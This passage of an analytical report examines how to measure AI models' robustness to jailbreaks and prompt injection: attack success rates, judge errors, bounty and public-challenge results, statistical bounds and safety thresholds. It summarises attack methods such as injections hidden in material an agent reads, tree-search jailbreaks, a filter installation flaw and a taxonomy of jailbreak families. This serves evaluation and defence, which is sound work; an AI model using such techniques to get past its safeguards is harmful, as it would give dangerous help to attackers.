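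A buyer worried about a single leaked database should limit the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds, since one success is enough to cause the harm. If each harmful answer adds a little more damage, as with spam, the share of attempts that succeed is more relevant.

### What developers report

Developers' most detailed figures are for prompt injection, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Anthropic reports results after one, ten and fifteen attempts for the fixed attacks. For the trained attacker, it counts both attempts and scenarios. OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 system card gives the share of attempts that succeed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests.

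| Model | Test | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Fixed prompt injections, several kinds of task | 0.1% within 1 attempt, 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | Trained attacker, coding tasks | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injections from the user | About 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injections hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% of attempts on average |
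| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber jailbreaks | Refuses 91.5% of requests |

These figures can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safer, because the attacks, tasks and counts all differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, refused 59% of requests in the cyber tests, so Astra does much better on single requests. But if an attacker sent each request ten times, Astra would fail to refuse at least once for between 8.5% and 59% of requests, and Sol for between 41% and over 99%. Because these ranges overlap, the published rates alone don't establish that Astra is also better against a persistent attacker. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, citing offline tests and red-teaming. A buyer would need the underlying numbers to set a pass mark based on that claim.

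In an article on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat criticized other developers for not separating prompt injection results by the environment in which an agent works. Results for Opus 4.6 differed widely between environments, as VentureBeat had reported in an earlier article. An attack on that model failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so a developer that published only that result could have advertised a success rate of zero. In a graphical interface, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the latter rate to 57.1%.

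Developers that publish more results also give critics higher attack success rates to quote. Anthropic calls its adaptive coding test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is a reasonable argument against treating 200 attempts as typical, but a buyer can choose a smaller number of attempts only if the developer publishes results for it.

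Rates from different system cards may not be comparable even when they come from one developer. Gray Swan, which ran the tests for Anthropic, found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the model reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected this in the Fable 5.1 card, added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the fixed set, and gave new results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the larger set. It is therefore better to compare the models using the figures in this card than the older ones. Filters also sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the fixed set to the older Opus 4.8, so the 1.0% rate is a result for the two models together.

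### Errors by the judge

Suppose that 1% of a system's responses really give harmful help. The judge catches 95% of these, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 2% of the other responses. The observed rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.93%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

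Here, (2.93% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 1%.

The correction is least reliable when successes are rare. The same observed rate of 2.93% implies a true rate of about 2.1% if the false positive rate is really 1%, but the formula gives a negative number if the false positive rate is 3%. Estimating a 2% false positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 human-labeled safe responses, whereas MLCommons had 859 labeled responses in total, safe and unsafe.

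The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the system and attack in question. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. They also cite real results in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, an attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a language model judge it was 64% and 36%.

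Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. Each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge had a 2% false positive rate and its errors were independent, a system that never gave harmful help would appear to fail on 87% of goals within 100 attempts. The correction formula works for single responses and can't correct this figure, so people need to check the flagged responses.

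### What happened when a study changed its judges

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first published in June 2026, tested attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A fast automated scorer guided the attacks and flagged likely successes. Three judge models then reviewed each flagged response, which counted as a success if at least two rated it harmful. The strongest attack, a tree search, succeeded on 11.51% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 6.10% against Fable 5.

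In a later revision, Franco used five newer judges and required four votes. The rates fell to 8.52% and 5.02% for the same number of attempts, so the new panel and voting rule appear to have cut the rate for Opus 4.8 by about a quarter. One of the original judges had accepted 99–100% of the flagged responses, so a response needed only one vote from the other two. The new judges also disagreed widely, with each calling between 20.0% and 66.5% of flagged attempts harmful.

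The revision includes results for several voting rules, pooling the tree search with one-shot persuasion:

| Model | One vote enough | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

With a limit of 5%, Fable 5 would pass under every rule. The other two would pass only if a response needed all five votes to count as a success. A requirement that names the judges but not the voting rule could therefore produce opposite verdicts.

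Empty replies also affect the comparison. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of these attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, the tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage under this attack came from not answering. An attempt blocked by a safeguard belongs in the total as a successful defense, but a blank caused by a technical fault should not count as a pass. A high share of blanks is also a reason to check for false refusals.

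Reviewing flagged responses removes false positives but can't recover successful attacks that the first scorer missed. To estimate how many it missed, the tester would also have to give the judges a random sample of unflagged responses. The judges should read each response to the end, because Franco found in a small manual check that roughly a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the requested content anyway.

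### Small samples and software details

Beyer and colleagues describe several sources of error unrelated to the judge. Common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use fewer. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a second product with a rate of 45% might be no safer.

Details of the setup can matter as much as sample size. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, varying the template that formats a conversation, the rules for filtering unusual text, and the numerical precision. A careful researcher might have made any of these choices, but the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it fell to 47%.

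Bugs in the testing software can also affect attack success rates. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolbox that Beyer also worked on, corrects errors in how earlier software splits text into tokens. The corrections raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models. Bugs like these make a product look safer than it is, so a supplier that runs its own tests has little incentive to find them. A contract should specify the software version and let the buyer's tester inspect the code.

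### Do rough rates still rank systems?

Supporters of simple success rates can reply that a buyer choosing between products only needs to know how they rank. Beyer and colleagues present a version of this argument themselves. Image generation advanced rapidly even though researchers criticized its standard measures as biased. Large differences are visible even in a test with 50 goals, and automated judges are the only practical way to score tests on a large scale. Some evidence supports this view. Fable 5 had the lowest rate of the three models under every voting rule, and FAR.AI's ranking stayed the same when the team changed its settings.

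The ranking of models is less reliable when rates are close or the test changes. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but better if three are required. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested closed models for the technology company Cisco, found that the models rank differently under single-message attacks than in longer conversations.

A larger gap between two systems' observed attack success rates gives some reason to trust their ranking more. Suppose that two systems are equally safe, successes are rare and the judge has the same sensitivity on both. A gap of two points could then come from an ordinary difference of about two points in the judge's false positive rates. A gap of 20 points would require those rates to differ by at least 20 points, which is much less likely but still possible. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges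 on over five million responses and found disagreements of up to 24% for particular models and 25% for particular attacks.

A buyer can't tell from even a reliable ranking whether a product meets a fixed limit. The buyer could instead set a relative limit, such as half the rate of a reference model in the same test, but false positives move the ratio of the measured rates closer to 1. If the product's true rate is 0.5% and the reference model's is 1%, the measured rates with the judge in the earlier example would be about 2.5% and 2.9%. The product would fail the test by a wide margin even though its true rate meets the limit. Relative limits are therefore more useful when the true rates are well above the judge's false positive rate.

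### What a report has to state

A reported rate is usable in a requirement only if the report states at least the following. The example is invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings and filters; any other model that answers; treatment of blank replies | Version 4.1 with the filters of 1 March; no other model; blocked requests count as failed attacks, and faults are rerun |
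| Goals | Number, source and proof that an answer would be harmful | 200 requests about dangerous pathogens, each confirmed by two specialists |
| Attack | Method, software version and the system used to develop it | Automated search, release 2.3, developed on version 4.1 |
| Attempts | Number per goal, what one attempt is, and whether the attacker learns from replies | 50 single messages per goal; the attacker sees each reply |
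| Result | Share of attempts and share of goals | 40 of 10,000 attempts (0.4%); 12 of 200 goals (6%) |
| Judge | Version, voting rule and error rates on this system under this attack | Five named models, four votes; people confirmed all 40 successes; the judges caught 95% of harmful responses in a labeled sample |
| Control | Result for plain requests, repeated equally often | 2 of 200 goals (1%) |
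| Uncertainty | Confidence interval | About 3% to 10% of goals |

The "attempts" item needs a definition because the word can mean different things within one study. In Franco's results, an attempt with a fixed disguise is one prompt, while an attempt with the tree search is a whole search that may use many prompts.

The confidence interval should be based on the number of goals rather than attempts, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic's coding test of Fable 5.1 involved 8,000 attempts but only 40 scenarios. If these are a fair sample of similar scenarios, the 95% interval for the share that the attacker can break within 200 attempts is roughly 62% to 89%.

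The report should also give results for each goal, so that a buyer can calculate the success rate for fewer attempts. If the attempts were independent, the number of successes per goal is enough. For a goal with two successes in 200 attempts, the chance that ten attempts picked at random include at least one success is 1 − (190 × 189) / (200 × 199), or 9.8%. The average of this figure over all goals is the success rate for ten attempts. If the attacker learned from earlier replies, the report should instead state which attempt was the first to succeed for each goal.

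## What does it show when testers find no jailbreak?

When testers find no jailbreak, the attack success rate is zero, but this may be because the safeguards are strong or because the search was weak. In early 2025 Anthropic published a result like this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Soon afterwards, participants in a public challenge did find a jailbreak.

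### The bounty and the public challenge

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. They estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. The goal was a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that got answers to all ten questions on a list about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of harmful information as the average answer from a model without safeguards. Participants received a description of the system, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted.

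Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None got past the filters on all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on an installation error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the filters. A buyer probably should count such a finding, because an attacker can exploit either an installation error or a weakness in the filter.

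The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the testers' failure to find a jailbreak is only weak evidence that a version people would want to use would be robust.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and asked eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

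The two tests used different questions and participants, so they are not a controlled comparison. The challenge also gave attackers an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, which it would not do in a real attack. But the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, so some failures in a test like this may be due to the grader.

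Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty looked only for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps, and by that standard testers did find failures.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later versions, again with eight questions each. They call an attack high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

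| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The zero in the third row is the one that experts outside the program later overturned by finding universal jailbreaks.

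### The bound for a clean result

Suppose that an attack has the same chance *p* of success in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred in any patient. A tester needs 299 clean trials to support the claim "below 1%", 2,995 for "below 0.1%", and 29,956 for "below 0.01%".

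Common test sets are too small to test the lower limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful output 0.1% of the time. It would still get a clean result 73.1% of the time on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and 59.4% of the time on the 520 in AdvBench. On the largest set in that review, which has 2,100 requests, it would get a clean result about 12% of the time.

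A rule that allows no successful jailbreaks can also reject a good product. A product with a true jailbreak rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would fail a 299-trial test about 26% of the time. If the buyer instead allows one successful jailbreak in 473 trials, the confidence is the same and this product fails only about 8% of the time.

The bound on the jailbreak success rate has to account for successes the judge misses. If the judge misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's evaluators did, the tester needs 391 trials with no detected jailbreak, instead of 299, to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

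The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's production version, in which testers found no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If it were exactly as weak as the version with separate filters, which had four in 695,000 attempts, testers would expect to find 1.1 in 198,000 attempts and would find none about a third of the time. They would need around 520,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The production version may well be much stronger than its predecessor, but this result alone is weak evidence for that.

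### The population behind the number

FAR.AI's random search tested 1,000 variants from a pool of over 100 million and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result puts the upper limit on the share of variants that work at about 0.3%. A pool of 100 million could therefore still contain as many as 300,000 working variants, and an attacker needs only one.

That calculation assumes that every variant in the pool was equally likely to be sampled. Timm and colleagues instead spread the sample evenly over their 23 core strategies, so the 0.3% is a limit on the average across strategies. The sample included only about 43 variants of each strategy, and finding no jailbreak in 43 trials only supports a limit of 6.7% for that strategy. If half of the pool's variants used one strategy and 6.7% of those worked, there would be more than three million working variants.

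The bound also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, such as those that adapt to the target. The result depends on what the tester looks for, too. Amazon's narrow bypass of Fable 5, for example, is compatible with the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak.

Hours of human work are even harder to turn into a bound. If the bounty's 4,720 hours were independent trials, the chance of success in any one hour would be below about 0.06%. But someone who spends 40 hours on one idea has mostly tested that idea, and people get better with practice. For example, suppose that participants in the public challenge spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week. After five days without a success, or about 2,640 hours, the same calculation would have given a rate of at most one success per 880 hours. In the next 1,060 hours, four people passed all eight questions.

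It makes more sense to count people. If none of 183 attackers succeeds, the upper limit on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in similar time is 1.6%. In the challenge, 1.2% of participants passed all eight questions and 0.3% found a universal jailbreak, both below the limit calculated from the bounty. That limit would also have been a useful warning, since it allows for 160 successes among 10,000 attackers.

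Even this limit applies only to people like the participants, whom Anthropic chose partly for their ethical judgment. The program paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. Sharma and colleagues concede that participants might have found more powerful attacks with stronger incentives.

### Specifying coverage

A requirement can describe the population in advance as a grid. Each cell combines one value from each axis, and the requirement states which cells the tester must try and how many trials each one gets. Here is an invented example:

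| Axis | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Families of jailbreak from a published classification | 7 |
| Harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, cyber | 5 |
| Language | English, Mandarin, Hindi, Swahili | 4 |
| Input type | Single message, long conversation, image | 3 |
| Access tier | Public app, developer interface | 2 |

For the first axis, a buyer could use the seven families of attack in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025): impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, overloading the model's attention, disguised text, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. The team refined this classification using 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 students attacked a small model. Many attacks combine techniques, and the team labeled each conversation with every technique it used. MLCommons'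 rule of one category per attack makes a grid easier to fill but can hide combinations. A buyer who cares about particular combinations could add them as extra values on this axis.

The most obvious gap in testing is language. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Finding no jailbreak in English is therefore poor evidence that none exists in another language, such as Swahili.

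The example grid has 840 cells. If exactly one of them were completely unprotected, a tester who spread 299 random trials over the grid would miss it about 70% of the time. Running 299 trials in every cell would take 251,160 trials. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of values at least once. In this grid, 35 well-chosen cells are enough, which takes 10,465 trials. This would catch a weakness that affects all Hindi conversations or all images in the developer interface, but it could miss one that appears only when three particular values coincide.

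Testing many cells also raises the chance that at least one bad cell passes by luck. If the true rate were 1% in all 35 cells, between one and two of them would pass on average. To be 95% confident that all 35 limits hold, the tester needs 652 trials per cell without a jailbreak.

The requirement should name the skills needed to test each cell. A tester who can't read Hindi or recognize a useful answer about pathogens will report no jailbreaks in cells that require those skills, however the product behaves. So will an automated judge that can't recognize jailbreaks in that cell. Testers can check for both problems by first attacking a weak model in the same cell. If they find no jailbreaks there either, the cell should count as untested.

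### Are new findings drying up?

A discovery curve plots what testers have found against their effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the chance that at least one jailbreak has worked after each successive strategy, and uses the area under the curve to summarize how early jailbreaks appear.

The area alone can mislead a buyer who wants to know whether the search is finished. Suppose testers jailbreak each of two products on 40% of goals. In product A, all the successes come from the first strategy, and nine more strategies add none. In product B, all the successes come from the tenth strategy. B looks better by area because its jailbreaks came later, but its curve is still rising when the test stops, so testers should keep testing it.

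Testers can use the weaknesses they have found to estimate the chance of finding a new one. If many weaknesses have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Suppose 12 weaknesses each appear exactly once in 1,000 random attempts. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness is then roughly 12 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this probability that stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. If testers find no weaknesses, the simple estimate is zero, so they still need an upper limit such as the rule of three.

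A requirement should define what counts as a new jailbreak, or a tester could make the curve rise by rewording the same one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much each finding differs from known attacks and public benchmarks, and checks whether the finding works again in independent trials.

A flat curve may also mean that the testers have run out of ideas. For the first five days of Anthropic's challenge, a curve of complete successes would have been flat. A count of the questions each participant had passed would have been more informative, because people could get close before anyone fully succeeded.

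### Forecasting failures that the test didn't see

Testers can learn more from a test that finds no jailbreak if they send each prompt many times. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will nearly always look safe on a single try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small sample, then used the highest values to forecast how high it would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

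A prompt's score is −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its chance of producing the harmful output. Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of success and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would succeed about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

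They tried this on Claude models with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

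A factor of ten is a wide margin for a pass mark. Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its tries.

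The forecast is reliable only if the larger set of prompts resembles the sample, and it does not cover attackers who adapt. A buyer could still use it to fail a product in which testers found no jailbreak, for example if the forecast for a year's traffic exceeded the limit. A low forecast would be much weaker evidence that the product meets the limit, because a new technique could produce prompts unlike any in the sample.

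### Who trusts a clean result

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that their production version offers "strong protection against universal jailbreaks". Anthropic is more careful in its own summary, saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak "yet" and that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. FAR.AI treats a model that fails its test as lacking state-of-the-art security, but accepts that a model that passes may still be insecure. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, complains that outsiders get contradictory signals, because jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and hard in some company papers.

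People disagree about this result partly because they use it for different purposes. A developer comparing two versions of a filter can learn a lot from running a bounty on each under the same rules, even if neither bounty finds every jailbreak. But no bounty held so far can assure a buyer that attacks will succeed less than once in a million attempts. By the rule of three, that would take about three million attempts with no successes, all independent and typical of real attacks.

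A buyer can also test the testers. Before the search starts, someone outside the team could plant ten weaknesses in the product, for instance by switching off a filter for one language or file type. If the team finds only four, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. If it finds all ten, the buyer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 74% of similar weaknesses. The planted weaknesses should vary in difficulty, and at least a few should require an adaptive attack, because finding ten easy ones doesn't show that the team can find harder ones.

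## Where should the threshold lie, and who sets it?

A test can show that attacks on a product succeed less than 1% of the time, but not whether 1% is low enough. Published figures offer little guidance. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends that models refuse at least 80% of harmful biology and chemistry requests. xAI's limit is nominally stricter, since its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on these subjects, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model. Each developer used its own questions, so a model with Meta's 98% isn't necessarily safer than one that barely meets the Shanghai figure.

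A developer or buyer can justify a threshold by the harm it would allow, what other developers achieve, or how capable the model is.

### Starting from tolerable harm

Starting from harm is attractive because it ties the threshold to the safeguards' purpose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should follow the practice of operators in aviation and nuclear power. Each company would state the greatest risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity, and then show what level of safeguard performance keeps the risk below that. They argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it loosens.

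The calculation itself is short:

allowed success rate = tolerated incidents per year / (attempts per year × share of successes that lead to an incident)

Suppose a buyer would tolerate one serious incident per century, expects 10,000 attempts a year, and thinks that one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to an incident. The share of attempts that may produce a harmful answer is then 0.01 / (10,000 × 0.001), or 0.1%. But if the number of attempts and the share of harmful answers that lead to an incident could each be ten times higher or lower, the limit could be anywhere from 10% to 0.001%. Many products could meet a 10% limit, while verifying a 0.001% limit would take about 300,000 trials without a harmful answer.

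Because the uncertainty is this large, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies use tolerable risk to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Few companies have taken the first step. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

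### Starting from what other developers achieve

The best argument for basing a threshold on what peers achieve is that a supplier can't easily call it impossible if a competitor already meets it. The same argument applies to commitments. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median framework scored 18%, but a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%. The safeguards in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard are likewise ones that some developers already use.

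The weakness of setting a threshold at the industry median is that the whole industry may be unsafe. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. Specialists wrote 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users, and the team sent each prompt ten times to 52 models, without jailbreaks. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one theme, which the paper keeps anonymous for safety, most of the models answered every prompt, so a buyer who set the minimum refusal rate at the industry median would set it at zero. Even the four best models answered up to 83% of the prompts on that theme.

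Peer models also change over time. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models within weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. A contract that required a product to be "at least as safe as GPT-5.5" would have become about 15 points easier to meet without anyone editing it. A buyer should therefore record the reference model's score on a specific date and not let the floor drop below it if the model gets worse. Several companies in Stelling's study measure risk relative to competitors, which could let them all weaken their standards together.

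A supplier could use the same data to argue against a high floor. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, so an attacker whom one product refuses can use another. This argument assumes that different models' answers are equally useful. Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a response contained the substance requested, not whether it was accurate or complete, and a more capable model would probably give better help.

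### Starting from the model's capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base their frameworks mainly on capability. The developer defines a dangerous level of ability in advance, tests for it, and commits to a response if the model reaches it. (Anthropic's policy has been in its third version since February 2026, according to Future AGI.) The argument for this approach is proportionality, since a small model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need the safeguards of one that can. The Frontier Model Forum points out that capability is also easier to measure than risk. It finds that most companies use nearly the same threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

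The tier usually doesn't specify how strong the safeguards have to be. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known biological weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. The two tiers are roughly equivalent, yet in the first round of BioTIER tests Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the dangerous prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 67.2%. Some of the gap may be deliberate, since 149 of the prompts concern dual-use research that OpenAI may want its model to discuss. But a tester could not determine from either company's tier which of the two rates is a pass.

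The developer also decides whether its model has reached the tier. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic threat scenario, which takes a good deal of judgment to assess. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers credited Meta's previous framework with the only outcome-based thresholds in the industry but considered the trigger for mitigation too high. They criticized xAI's numerical thresholds for covering few risks and for not specifying what happens when a model exceeds them. xAI's 1-in-20 limit applies to an internal benchmark, so outsiders can't check the official figure. Grok 4.20 answered about 20% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in May and 32% in July, but these results don't prove a breach because BioTIER's questions differ from those in xAI's benchmark.

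### What the 80% minimum means

Shanghai AI Lab combines refusals and capability in one score. For biology, the score is the average of a model's refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests and its error rates on two tests of hazardous knowledge. A model that scores below 55% crosses a "yellow line", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The lab got 55% by assuming refusal rates of 80%, accuracy equal to that of human experts on one knowledge test (60.5%), and accuracy of 80% on the other.

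Three of the models the lab tested show that an average can't enforce a minimum. The combined scores below follow from the lab's published results.

| Model | Refusals, first set | Refusals, second set | Knowledge, first test | Knowledge, second test | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 74.0% | 71.6% | 48.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 89.9% | 95.6% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 52.9% |
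| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 84.4% | 66.7% | 29.2% |

Llama misses the 80% minimum on one set but stays on the safe side of the line because it has less knowledge, while Claude exceeds the minimum on both sets and still crosses the line because it has more. This is sensible for an early warning, since a knowledgeable model deserves more attention even if it usually refuses. It would be odd as a requirement for safeguards, because even if Claude had refused 100% on the first set (the score would be 55.4%), its supplier could not have passed unless the second rate also stayed close to 95%.

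The lab calls the yellow line a preliminary reference and wants more detailed threat modeling before anyone relies on it. It also tested the models without seriously trying to get around their refusals, so the refusal half of the formula is poor evidence of how a model would behave under attack. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request, but an old public jailbreak worked every time.

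These thresholds may already be out of date. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five kinds of risk, none of them biological or chemical. The framework the lab based its tests on reached version 2.0 in July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

In June 2026 GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much they should improve as models do. It has seven recommendations:

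1. Developers report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false refusals.
2. They report robustness in a standard way, including how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
3. They assess each major deployment separately, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
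4. They specify how the safeguards must get stronger as the model becomes more helpful to attackers, even within one capability tier.
5. They report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
6. They give vetted researchers access to capabilities that others can't use.
7. They add other oversight wherever they relax the model's own restrictions for those researchers.

The fourth recommendation addresses the gap in the companies' frameworks. Without this recommendation, a model that has just entered a wide tier would need the same protection as one that is about to leave it.

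GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, access controls and monitoring to show which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. A buyer could then ask for a level and leave the details to the standard. But if a level were an average of the separate scores, excellent filters could make up for accounts that anyone can open under a false name. If it were the lowest score, a developer couldn't get credit for using one safeguard to cover the weakness of another, which is the usual reason for having several. GovAI describes the framework as preliminary, so testers can't yet use it to fail a product.

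### What official texts demand

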